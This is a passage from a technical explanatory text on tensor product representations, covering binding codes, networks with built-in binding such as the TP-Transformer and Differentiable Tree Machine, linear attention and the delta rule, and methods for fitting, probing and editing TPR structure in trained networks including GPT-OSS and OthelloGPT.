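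Using a different shift for each role would generally prevent the two sentences from colliding, but it wouldn't allow unlimited exact storage. A code of n bits has 2ⁿ states, while two unrestricted n-bit fillers have 2²ⁿ combinations. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, ten arbitrary words need about 100 bits. A code of fixed size can therefore store one binding or a limited amount of content exactly, but not structures of unlimited size.

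### Choosing a code

A TPR with orthonormal roles is the sensible choice when the roles are few and known in advance, such as the arguments of a verb or the first twenty places in a list. It is also the safer choice when the fillers are new or continuous, such as descriptions of images, because recovering a filler doesn't require a list of possible answers.

HRRs suit structures with few parts but many possible positions, such as deep trees, when the symbols come from a known vocabulary. The vector size they need depends on the number of terms in the sum, and depth by itself adds only a little error. Plate advises against using HRRs for long unstructured lists and suggests breaking long sequences into chunks, each with its own vector. MAP and Binary Spatter Codes take less computation, since they need only sign changes or bit operations, but they require permutations wherever nesting matters.

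All the compressed codes work best with random-looking vectors, which sensors and trained networks seldom produce. Plate solves this by translating each non-random vector into a random one before binding it, using a matrix memory that stores pairs as a sum of outer products.

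## Building tensor product binding into trained networks

In most of the examples so far, a designer chose the roles, decided which symbol fills which role, and supplied the vectors. A network that works with ordinary text has to learn all of this. It learns by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change to each weight would change the *loss*, a measure of the network's error, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

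Gradients pass easily through binding. Suppose a network forms T = f ⊗ r, and G is a grid holding the gradient of the loss for each entry of T. The gradient for the filler is then G r and the gradient for the role is Gᵀf, so each vector's gradient comes from unbinding G with the other vector. Choosing a symbol or a role is harder to train. A choice such as "this word is the subject" has no useful gradient, because a small change in the network's weights usually doesn't change it. Most networks with learned roles avoid such choices during training. Some compute role vectors directly from the input, and others use *soft selection*, which takes a weighted mixture of all the available vectors, so the mixture's weights can change gradually.

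### Soft selection in a question-answering network

*Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) applied soft selection to SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of text from the article. For each word, the network computes a weight for each of 100 symbols and 20 roles, using the word's vector and the code of the previous word. The filler is the weighted sum of the symbol vectors, and the role is the weighted sum of the role vectors. Both have ten dimensions, so the code for a word is a grid of 100 numbers. The symbols and roles have no meaning before training.

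The loss combines the error in the answers with a penalty. The penalty has the same form as the one on blends in Gradient Symbolic Computation, and it is zero only if the network selects a single symbol and a single role for the word. It applies only during training and is multiplied by 0.00001, so the network can still mix symbols or roles.

The network was BiDAF, a strong question-answering system of the time, with one layer replaced. It found exactly the right stretch of text for 66.6% of the test questions, compared with 67.1% for the original BiDAF. The researchers wanted interpretability, which they studied in a smaller version of the network. There, 96% of the words that strongly activated role 9 were determiners such as "the" and "its". Verbs and adjectives made up 82% of the words in role 17, but only 4% of verbs received that role. Role 10 separated every "areas" from every "area",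 so it recorded whether a word was plural, which is a property of the word rather than its position. The learned roles therefore only partly match grammatical categories.

In this network each word has its own grid with a single binding, so the network doesn't have to unbind anything from a sum. *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations* (2018) goes further by keeping several compressed bindings in the network's state and updating it through explicit binding and unbinding.

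### A trainable memory for stories

The bAbI tasks are 20 kinds of simple reasoning problem. Each problem gives a short story, with sentences such as "Mary went to the kitchen", and asks a question with a one-word answer. Smolensky and colleagues worked out theoretically how TPRs could solve such problems. In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network called TPR-RNN to solve them from examples, using only the error in the final answer.

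TPR-RNN multiplies each word's vector elementwise by a learned vector for the word's position in the sentence, then sums the results. Five small networks turn this sum into two entity vectors and three relation vectors. Its memory F is a third-order tensor that stores facts as entity ⊗ relation ⊗ entity.

Stories change, so the network has to replace old facts. Suppose Mary moves from the kitchen to the garden. The network unbinds F with the vectors e for Mary and r for the location relation, which returns the old target w, ideally the kitchen. It then adds

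e ⊗ r ⊗ (g − w),

where g is the vector for the garden. The next lookup returns w + |e|²|r|²(g − w), where |e| and |r| are the lengths of the two vectors. This is exactly g if the lengths multiply to 1, but nothing in the design forces them to.

Another operation keeps the old target under a different relation, which could serve as "previous location". A third stores a reversed link, so the network can get from the milk to Mary as well as from Mary to the milk. To answer a question, the network does three lookups in a row, using the result of each as the entity for the next. It rescales the vector between lookups but doesn't clean it up.

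Trained on all 20 tasks together, TPR-RNN had an average error of 1.3%, compared with 6.4% for the best earlier system compared. Trained on each task separately with only the basic write operation, it failed 8 tasks (error above 5%). Adding the reversed links reduced the failures to one. On one task, runs either reached perfect accuracy or got stuck, depending on their random starting weights.

### Splitting sentences and images into roles and fillers

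An outer product can combine any entity with any relation, so a network that can find Mary's location should also be able to find what she is carrying, even if no training story has her carrying anything. Schlag and Schmidhuber tested this with five new names, some of which appeared in only a few of the training tasks. Accuracy stayed high on the tasks where a name had never appeared during training.

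In a later, less favourable test, Park, Choi and Lee (*Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, 2024) swapped names between bAbI tasks so that each task's test stories contained names absent from its training stories. TPR-RNN's error rose from 0.8% to 8.7%. The error of Transformer-XL, which has no tensor product memory, rose from 3.7% to the same 8.7%. Park and colleagues attribute such failures to the step before binding. If the small networks extract a slightly different vector for Mary from an unfamiliar kind of sentence, the lookup fails however well the outer product works.

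Their remedy makes the parts of a binding compete for the words. The network starts with a rough guess at each role, filler and unbinding vector. It then divides each word's attention weight among these guesses, so a word that contributes strongly to the filler contributes less to the roles. The network updates each guess with a weighted average of the words, and can repeat the process several times. Each guess has a fixed job, such as "first role" or "filler", which determines where the network uses the result. This reduced error on the swapped names from 8.7% to 5.6% for TPR-RNN, and from 2.9% to 1.2% for Fast Weight Memory, a related network that reads one word at a time. On a separate memory task, the competition also made the learned role vectors nearly orthogonal, and the unbinding vectors closely matched them.

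Another solution is to supply the split instead of having the network learn it. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for languages such as Yupik, which build long words from many meaningful parts. A rule-based analyser identifies the parts, the model encodes them as a TPR, and a second network learns to compress the result. The proposal also includes a training loss based on unbinding. However, someone has to write an analyser for each language.

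Images have no comparable grammar. Sun and colleagues also point out that, with a fixed set of fillers and roles, only isolated points in the space of all grids are exact TPRs, which a network has trouble learning to produce. Their Soft TPR accepts any grid close to an exact one, which also allows for cases that don't divide neatly into roles and fillers. The training data includes pairs of images that differ in a known subset of properties, such as floor colour, so the network still gets some help dividing images into roles and fillers. The method outperformed systems that give each property its own block of numbers, especially when later tasks had little training data.

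### Role vectors inside a transformer

*Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TP-Transformer, which adds binding to attention. Each attention head computes a role vector as well as a query, a key and a value. The head computes the role from the position that is attending, and the filler is the average of the values it retrieves. The head binds the two, and the layer sums the bindings from all its heads.

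The role vector is meant to fix an ambiguity. Suppose that in (a/b)/(c/d), position a reads from b and position c reads from d, and in the next layer another position reads equally from a and c. With one head per layer and no other processing, that position gets the same sum as it would for (a/d)/(c/b), where a reads from d and c from b. The TP-Transformer multiplies whatever a reads by a's role vector and whatever c reads by c's, so the two sums differ. A standard transformer can also resolve the ambiguity with more heads or its nonlinear layers, but it has to learn how.

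Each head's value and role have 64 numbers, so their full outer product would have 4,096, too many to be practical. The TP-Transformer keeps only the diagonal, which is the elementwise product used in Multiply-Add-Permute. Schlag and colleagues argue that training can make up for much of the loss, because the learned weights determine which features of the value and role end up on the diagonal. In their derivation, they go further and call the result an optimal 64-number summary of the outer product. This assumes that the most informative summaries are single products of one feature of the value and one of the role. A quantity such as v_1r_1 + v_2r_2 would use two of the 64 entries. They expected the full product to work better, but could use it only with vectors that were too small for the task.

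The task was to solve problems from the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 kinds of problem in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and other areas, written out character by character. An answer counted as correct only if every character was right.

| Model | Weights | Familiar kinds of problem | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
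| TP-Transformer, slightly smaller | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| TP-Transformer, much smaller | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

The largest model set a record in 2019, but part of its advantage may have come from its additional weights. At nearly equal size, the model with role vectors scored one point higher than the standard transformer on familiar problems and about one point lower on extrapolation. The smallest version is better evidence for role vectors, since it roughly matched the standard transformer with a third fewer weights. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much wider gap on mixed arithmetic, with 83% for the TP-Transformer and 61% for the standard one, but the TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million steps and the standard one for 700,000.

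Some of the learned roles were easy to interpret. In one head, digits in numerators and denominators had different role vectors. When one fraction was divided by another, the roles in the second fraction swapped, as in the rule that dividing by a fraction is the same as multiplying by its inverse.

### Learning which tree operations to apply

The Differentiable Tree Machine, which Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns far less of the symbolic machinery. Car, cdr and cons are fixed matrices, and a transformer learns only when to use them and on which trees. At each step, the machine writes a new tree to its memory:

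w_car car(A) + w_cdr cdr(B) + w_cons (cons(C, D) + s ⊗ r_root).

The three weights add up to 1, s is a symbol for the new root, and A, B, C and D are weighted mixtures of the trees already in memory. The last tree is the output. The loss is the squared error at each node that should be filled, plus a penalty for any content at nodes that should be empty.

During training, the machine mixes operations and trees heavily. This is risky for cons, because combining two mixtures loses the information about which left part belonged with which right part. Nonetheless, the weights settled on single choices by the end of training, even though nothing penalized mixing, so the researchers could read the result as a program.

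The machine was trained on 10,000 examples per task. Three tasks required converting sentences to or from logical form. The machine scored 100% on all of them, including tests with new adjectives and tests with longer strings of adjectives in new tree positions. Standard and tree-based versions of transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network for sequences) scored 0% with new adjectives and at most 19% with new structures. The fourth task was to run a sequence of car and cdr operations named in the input. The machine scored 95% on familiar examples, below the other networks' 100%, but it scored 93% on new structures, where the others scored between 47% and 74%.

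This ability depended on the machine's fixed operations and on soft selection during training. When the machine had to learn the matrices for car, cdr and cons instead of using fixed ones, it still handled new words almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new structures fell from 100% to 35%. When it had to make hard choices during training instead of using mixtures, its accuracy fell below 10%.

The trained machine also learned to insert words such as "by", although none of its operations does this directly. It took the cdr of a tree with no right branch, which gave an empty tree, then used cons to put the new word above two empty branches.

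The machine also has practical limits. Its inputs and outputs must be trees with a shared vocabulary. It runs for a preset number of steps, between 12 and 28, and uses a separate transformer layer for each, as *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* describes. Most of its 72 million weights are in the matrix that compresses whole trees for the transformer.

The 2024 sparse version by Soulos and colleagues replaces that matrix with attention over the occupied nodes, which cuts the total to about a million weights. It runs about 13 times as fast. Keeping only the 1,024 largest nodes of each tree reduces memory use from 9.7 to 1.8 gigabytes, but accuracy on new structures drops from 100% to 95%. The sparse version can also process plain sequences by treating each word as a tree with one node.

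The following table compares the sparse machine with a standard transformer, using the best of five runs. Program translation converts code from one small language to another. SCAN turns commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions, and GeoQuery turns questions about geography into database queries.

| Test | Standard transformer | Sparse tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program translation, familiar variable names | 100% | 100% |
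| Program translation, new variable name | 3% | 61% |
| SCAN, familiar kinds of command | 100% | 100% |
| SCAN, new word | 0% | 99% |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 7% | 75% |
| SCAN, very different word combinations | 2% | 3% |
| GeoQuery, familiar kinds of question | 88% | 73% |
| GeoQuery, new question templates | 79% | 20% |

The machine is strongest at handling new words, because its fixed operations move them around like any others. Its result on longer sequences depended on training with parse trees of the correct outputs, and accuracy fell to 6% when simple left-aligned trees were used instead. The transformer did clearly better than the machine on GeoQuery, which has real questions and only about 500 training examples.

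### Linear attention as a tensor product memory

TPRs also turn up in a simplified form of attention that researchers developed to save computation. Standard attention converts the inner products of a query q with all the keys k_i into positive weights that add up to 1. This requires the network to keep every earlier key and value. *Linear attention* leaves out the conversion, so the order of the calculation can change:

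Σ_i (k_i · q) v_i = (Σ_i v_i ⊗ k_i) q = S q.

The matrix S is a TPR. Keys act as roles, values as fillers, and the query as the unbinding vector. The network adds v ⊗ k to S for each new symbol, so S stays the same size however long the text gets. Many versions first pass keys and queries through a simple function, which doesn't affect the argument.

S can also be seen as a set of *fast weights*, which a network changes as it processes its input, unlike the slow weights it learns in training. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) makes this connection and uses TPR theory to explain two weaknesses of linear attention. The first is intrusion between overlapping keys, which is hard to avoid once the text has more symbols than the keys have dimensions. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes the same limit. The second is that plain addition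 cannot correct a stored fact, so storing "garden" under a key that already holds "kitchen" leaves both there.

The *delta rule* addresses this by looking up the old value before writing:

new S = S + β(v − S k) ⊗ k.

The number β sets the strength of the correction, and the network computes it afresh for each symbol. To see the effect, look up k in the new memory:

(new S) k = S k + β(k · k)(v − S k).

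If k has length 1, this equals (1 − β) S k + βv, so β = 0 keeps the old value, β = ½ gives the midpoint between old and new, and β = 1 replaces the old value exactly. For other lengths, β is multiplied by k · k, so a key of length 2 with β = 1 gives 4v − 3S k, which badly overshoots v. TPR-RNN's write operation is the same rule with β = 1 and the outer product e ⊗ r as its key.

Overwriting the value stored under one key changes the results for other keys unless they are orthogonal to it. Suppose a network starts with an empty memory and, using β = 1, stores f_a under the key r_1 = (1, 0) and then f_b under the key r_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Looking up r_2 returns exactly f_b, but looking up r_1 returns 0.64 f_a + 0.6 f_b, because storing f_b partly overwrote f_a. Presenting the pairs repeatedly would remove this error, as in Widrow–Hoff learning, but a network processing a text normally writes each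 pair only once.

Networks that use the delta rule in place of plain addition are called Delta Networks. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) extends them with recurrent connections, so that the network's previous output helps to determine its next key, value and β. Another extension exploits the fact that the rule can be written as

new S = S(I − βk ⊗ k) + βv ⊗ k,

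where I is the identity matrix. With β = 2 and a key of length 1, the factor in brackets is a reflection. For k = (1, −1)/√2 and v = 0, it swaps the two columns of S, and so exchanges the contents of two registers in one step. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) cites DeltaProduct, a 2025 method that uses products of such reflections to help networks keep track of changing states.

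Better memory rules have produced modest gains on ordinary text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Park and colleagues list a *perplexity* of 37.5 for a linear transformer and 36.7 for a Delta Network. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Their competitive splitting method lowered each figure by only about 1%. But on questions about single objects in simple images, it raised a linear transformer's accuracy from 69% to 99%.

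*Subspace carving*, a design from *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (June 2026), changes the roles themselves. It represents each filler by several vectors and gives each context its own subspace, spanned by a few directions that must be orthogonal to one another. The subspaces of different contexts may overlap, so a space can hold many more contexts than if they all had to be orthogonal, although overlapping contexts can in principle interfere with one another.

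### Why standard transformers remain dominant

Explicit binding has helped most on tests that require recombining familiar parts in new ways, using data with a clear symbolic structure. On broader tasks, it has helped little or hurt. Results were nearly equal in accuracy on SQuAD, within about a point in either direction on mathematics for models of equal size, and clearly worse on GeoQuery. Building tree structure into a network improves performance a lot on tasks about trees, but may reduce it when the patterns in the data are less tidy.

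Storage is another obstacle. Schlag and Schmidhuber note that training a tensor memory requires storing all its values at every input step, and it has many more changing values per learned weight than an ordinary recurrent network. The TP-Transformer avoids large tensors by using elementwise products, but loses much of what distinguishes a TPR from simpler forms of multiplication.

Training on large amounts of varied data may also provide some of the abilities that explicit binding was meant to provide. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) suggest that large-scale text prediction is a form of learning to learn, which can teach a network to combine familiar parts without a special architecture. If standard networks develop TPR-like codes on their own, as McCoy and colleagues argue, building them in may add little.

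These comparisons don't settle what explicit binding could contribute to a large language model. The TP-Transformer had 49 million weights and the first tree machine had 72 million. Soulos and colleagues compared only models trained from scratch on each task, to separate the effect of the architecture from that of earlier training.

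## Testing whether a trained network uses tensor product structure

Ordinary networks have no outer products built in, but they might still learn vectors with the form of a TPR. Smolensky raised this possibility in 1990, when learning rules and simulators seemed too weak for networks to learn linguistic representations. Researchers can now test for this structure by building a TPR and checking whether it can replace the network's own vectors.

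### Fitting a TPR to a network's vectors

McCoy and colleagues call their version of this test DISCOVER. Their first example is a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, and which learned to reverse lists of letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list such as QMZ into a vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, receives only this vector and writes ZMQ. The test has four steps:

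1. Propose a role scheme, such as position counted from the right, and use it to describe every list as a set of bindings.
2. Compute the vector W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b for each list, with the grid in brackets written out as one long vector. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant vector b to minimize the mean squared difference between these vectors and the encoder's.
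3. For lists not used in the fitting, give the decoder the fitted vectors instead of the encoder's.
4. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole output correctly. This is the *substitution accuracy*.

The decoder never trains on the fitted vectors, so it can succeed only if they resemble the encoder's vectors in the ways that affect its output. The test can easily fail because a sum of bindings is a restrictive formula. For instance, roles that count positions from the left describe every list completely, but TPRs with these roles were poor replacements for the reversing network's vectors.

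The matrix W allows the grid and the network's vectors to have different sizes. In this example the filler and role vectors have 20 numbers each, so W reduces a grid of 400 numbers to 64. But W also makes the test less specific, because holographic reduced representations and the other main compressed codes can also be written as a matrix times a TPR. A network that used one of them would pass just as easily. Passing is therefore evidence that a network combines fillers with roles by some kind of multiplication and adds up the results, but it doesn't show which kind. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since their hypothesis concerns the whole family of codes.

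McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, applying it to recurrent networks and to models that turn sentences into vectors. They called the fitted models Tensor Product Decomposition Networks. In a 2020 follow-up, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues introduced learned role schemes and used fitted TPRs to edit a network's vectors and change its output. The August 2026 study returned to hand-designed role schemes because it examined how networks encode structure in cases where researchers already have a good idea of what they encode.

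### Networks that copy, reverse and interleave lists

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of one to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so QMZVR becomes QRMVZ. They used four architectures:

- a multi-layer perceptron, which processes all the letters at once
- a recurrent network
- a transformer, whose encoder produces one vector per letter
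- a "bottleneck" transformer of their own design, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position.

They trained ten copies of the network for each combination of architecture and task, and nearly all the outputs were correct. They then fitted a TPR to every copy under each of five role schemes, making 600 fits.

Roles that count from both ends worked in every case. The average substitution accuracy was 97.3% for the reversing bottleneck transformer and above 99% for the other eleven combinations. The worst of the ten copies of the reversing recurrent network reached 99.98%. The ordinary transformer is the easiest case because each of its vectors probably has to represent only one letter, and the TPR fitted to each vector had a single binding. The other three architectures had to represent up to six letters in one vector.

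How well the other schemes fit mostly depends on what the task requires. Counting from the left usually worked better than counting from the right for copying, and worse for reversing. Neither worked well for most interleaving networks, because interleaving uses both ends of the list. The bag of words failed on all three tasks. Neighbour roles always did worse than both-ends roles, even though there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 both-ends roles, so having more parameters isn't enough to produce a good fit.

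As a check, the researchers also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, which doesn't depend on the order of the input. The bag of words now fit reasonably well, but even the best scheme reached only 93.5% for the sorting recurrent network and 87.1% for the sorting transformer. These networks may use something looser than a TPR, or a role scheme that nobody has tried.

Both-ends roles can express everything that left-hand positions can, so they would fit even a network that only counts from the left. Their success therefore doesn't show that a network counts from both ends. To find the simplest adequate scheme, researchers would have to merge or remove roles until accuracy fell. McCoy and colleagues didn't try this, because any close fit was enough for their purpose.

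### What language models store at a period

Language models have a separate vector for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). McCoy and colleagues began with the vector for the period at the end of a sentence, the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. They studied five layers in each of seven models with downloadable weights, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b.

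The researchers first tested whether the period's vector contains the sentence at all. For each model and layer, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector, and counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right. The decoders were always correct for sentences like "The spy helped the poet". They usually recovered more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of a set of more complex sentences.

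They then gave the same decoders fitted TPRs. With subject, verb and object as roles, the decoders remained perfect on the simple sentences. On lists, both-ends roles did about as well as the models' own vectors. Using the preceding word as the role did much worse, despite providing 301 roles instead of 12. On complex sentences, both-ends roles clearly beat syntactic ones, even when the researchers trained new decoders to output a parse, so the period's vector seems to encode mainly word order.

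On complex sentences, the decoders often did better with the fitted vectors than with the real ones they had trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have an imperfect TPR structure, and that the decoder relies on this structure, which the fitted formula reproduces without the noise. This is plausible, but the formula starts from the actual words and their positions, so it can supply information that the model's own vector has partly lost. High substitution accuracy therefore shows that the fitted TPR contains what the decoder needs, but not that the model's vector contains everything in the TPR.

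### Replacing GPT-OSS's record of its input

Since the researchers trained the period decoders themselves, those results don't show that a language model uses the structure in its own work. To test this, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS do six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning active sentences into passive ones
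- putting past-tense sentences into the present
- turning statements into yes/no questions.

They replaced the model's vectors at every token of the problem, in all 25 layers, and then had the model generate its answer. They did not replace the vectors for the instructions and worked examples, because that text was the same in every prompt.

The best role scheme treats each token's vector as a record of that token and all earlier ones. Each role combines the recorded token's position in the structure with the position of the token whose vector records it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the verb", while the vector at "poet" contains it in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". This allows a word to affect different parts of the sentence differently, but it requires 1,130 roles for passive sentences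 and 3,771 for Python programs.

With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors; the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector records only its own token did worse, so the model's vectors evidently combine information from several tokens. On the three grammar tasks, both-ends roles came close to the syntactic ones. The best scheme had more roles than any other on five of the six tasks, which may have helped it. But on the logic task, it beat both-ends roles despite having fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

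In the arithmetic result, the fitted TPRs describe how GPT-OSS records the problem but not how it gets from that record to an answer. A sum with a separate term for each number can't contain the product −6 × 3 in a form that a linear readout could extract for all choices of numbers. GPT-OSS must therefore still do the multiplication after the replacement, probably in the vectors of the tokens it generates, which the researchers left unchanged. The fitted TPRs also don't explain how the model builds its record of the problem, which it presumably does without computing outer products.

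### Editing a single binding

If a network's vector is a sum of bindings, changing one binding should change the network's behaviour accordingly. McCoy and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To move "polite" from the object to the subject, they used the fitted vectors to compute

new E = E − W(f_polite ⊗ r_object adjective) + W(f_polite ⊗ r_subject adjective),

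where E is the network's own vector. The constant b is already part of E and stays the same.

In a small example without W, suppose f_polite = (2, 1), r_object adjective = (0.6, 0.8) and r_subject adjective = (1, 0). The grid to subtract has rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the grid to add has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). The change has rows (0.8, −1.6) and (0.4, −0.8), so every number in the grid changes. If the network's vector is a TPR, all other bindings stay the same. In GPT-OSS, W spreads the change over the 2,880 numbers of each vector. The researchers also had to repeat the edit, with the appropriate roles, at every layer and every token whose vector should record the word differently.

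GPT-OSS should then behave as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put the sentence into the present tense, it did so in 98% of cases. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
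| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Change one letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other edits must have worked much less well. Edits to the list-processing networks that use a single vector succeeded almost every time. Edits that replaced one noun with another in the period vectors of the seven language models worked nearly as well as leaving the vectors unedited.

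Changing only the edited word's own vectors usually worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly in that word's own vectors, and information about structure across the vectors of several tokens.

An edit that moves a word might change only its place in the word order, without affecting any grammatical role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth word to eighth. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", the edit moves the adjective to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it moves the adjective from the object into the phrase that follows. If only word order counted, each edit should work on the other sentence too. In tests of this kind with prepositional phrases, edits succeeded at least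 94% of the time on the right sentence and at most 7% of the time on the wrong one. With relative clauses, edits worked on the wrong sentence up to 61% of the time, so word order still has some influence on what these edits do.

### Leaving pairs out of the fit

A good fit doesn't prove that a network builds its bindings from separate filler and role vectors. With 26 letters and 21 both-ends roles, there are 546 possible pairs. A table giving each pair its own unrelated vector of 64 numbers would contain 34,944 numbers. The fitted TPRs for the list-processing networks have about 26,600 adjustable numbers, so they aren't much more constrained than that table. If the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors have at least as many as there are roles, a fitted TPR can reproduce any such table exactly.

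McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the fitting without certain pairs, such as A in first position or C in third, and then tested the fitted TPRs on lists containing those pairs. A fitted TPR can handle a new pair only if the network's vector for "C in third position" is related in a regular way to its vectors for C in other positions and for other letters in third position.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline, which assumes that a fit can place the letters from familiar pairs correctly and guess the rest without learning anything general about binding. If a list contains three unfamiliar pairs, three letters remain for three slots. These letters can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so guessing would be right one time in six. With n unfamiliar pairs the baseline is 1/n!, which is 1 for a single pair, 1/2 for two and 1/24 for four. Only lists with several unfamiliar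 pairs can therefore provide evidence of systematic binding.

To check the method, the researchers built two encoders whose structure they knew. One computed a TPR, and the other gave every role-filler pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when all the pairs had appeared in its training data. On new pairs, it still fitted the first encoder well but failed completely on the second.

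Trained networks mostly behaved like the first encoder. For larger numbers of unfamiliar pairs, accuracy was well above the baseline for eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and list task, for the periods of all seven language models, and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS's arithmetic and the ordinary transformer trained to interleave lists. Accuracy was also no better than the baseline at the first layer of some language models.

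Accuracy on arithmetic was poor even on the pairs set aside for tuning, at 43% for two unfamiliar pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One possible reason is that there are only nine nonzero digits, and each was missing from one position during fitting. The interleaving transformer's results are harder to explain, because fits to it were perfect on the tuning pairs and failed only on the final test pairs.

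Many of the successes depended on a penalty on filler and role vectors that use more dimensions than they need. In tuning tests on the fits for the periods of three language models, adding the penalty raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from zero to between 86% and 90%. One would expect this if the extra dimensions had allowed the fits to memorize pairs separately. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using different pairs from those in the final test, so the tuning doesn't undermine the result.

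These experiments withheld pairs only from the fitted TPR. The networks had seen the same pairs in their own training, so the results concern how regular their existing codes are and don't test whether a network can use a word in a role where it has never seen that word. For the language models, the held-out tests also used rigid templates, so that a pair missing under one role scheme was missing under the others. The other experiments used more varied sentences, but these still came from small artificial grammars, with 80 nouns in the period experiments. McCoy and colleagues leave ordinary text to future work, which would probably need a method that finds its own fillers and roles.

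### The squares of an Othello board

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for TPR structure by reading bindings out of a network's vectors, whereas DISCOVER reconstructs the vectors from the bindings. The network is OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that earlier researchers trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. It receives no description of the board, only a list of moves such as D3 and E3, and predicts which moves are legal next. Earlier work had nevertheless shown that its vectors contain the state of every square.

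The earlier studies used *linear probes*, which are linear readouts trained to extract particular information. Each of the 64 squares has three possible "colours": empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Scoring every combination therefore takes 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions of 512 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers in total. The probes don't encode the fact that "D4 is empty" and "D4 is the opponent's" concern the same square.

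Lee and colleagues treat squares as roles and colours as fillers. Their probe uses a learned linear map M to turn the network's vector h into a grid B = M(h) with 52 rows and two columns. The score for square s having colour c is then

r_s · (B f_c),

where r_s has 52 numbers and f_c has two. The square vectors take 3,328 numbers, the colour vectors 6 and the map M 53,248, which makes 56,582 in all. With about 58% as many numbers as the linear probes, this probe also identifies the squares with 99% accuracy. A version with separate vectors for rows and columns does about as well with 65,670 numbers.

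Lee and colleagues tested whether the saving arises only because the 192 directions overlap, in which case any compression would work. They compressed the linear probes with a standard method that ignores squares and colours. At about the same size as the TPR probe, the compressed probes' accuracy fell to 85%, and they needed about 1.5 times as many numbers to get back to 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the TPR probe, because it was trained at its reduced size, while the linear probes were compressed only after training.

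The researchers also edited the network's representation of the board. To change a square's colour, they replaced one binding in B, used a pseudoinverse of M to compute the corresponding change in h, and applied that change at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even after changes to several squares. But edits based on the ordinary linear probes also worked, so this result isn't evidence for the TPR account over one with separate directions.

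The probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network uses tensor product structure. As a control, Lee and colleagues gave each of the 192 combinations of square and colour its own random vector and encoded each board as the sum of its vectors. This code has no systematic binding, yet a TPR probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy.

The learned square vectors are the better evidence. For the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random code. OthelloGPT's vectors therefore have some of the similarity between neighbouring positions that Smolensky wanted from distributed roles. Lee and colleagues suggest that the separate directions found by linear probes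 may be projections of a richer structure, but they don't claim that the network itself represents the board as a TPR.

### Deriving four other methods from one fitted TPR

Researchers study the vectors inside networks with several methods, including linear probes, but usually give little explanation of why these methods should all work on the same vectors. Zhang and McCoy derived four of these methods from a single fitted TPR. They used small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and larger models that process sentences like "the actor will see the chef". In the recurrent networks, the fitted vectors had an average substitution accuracy of 99.97%.

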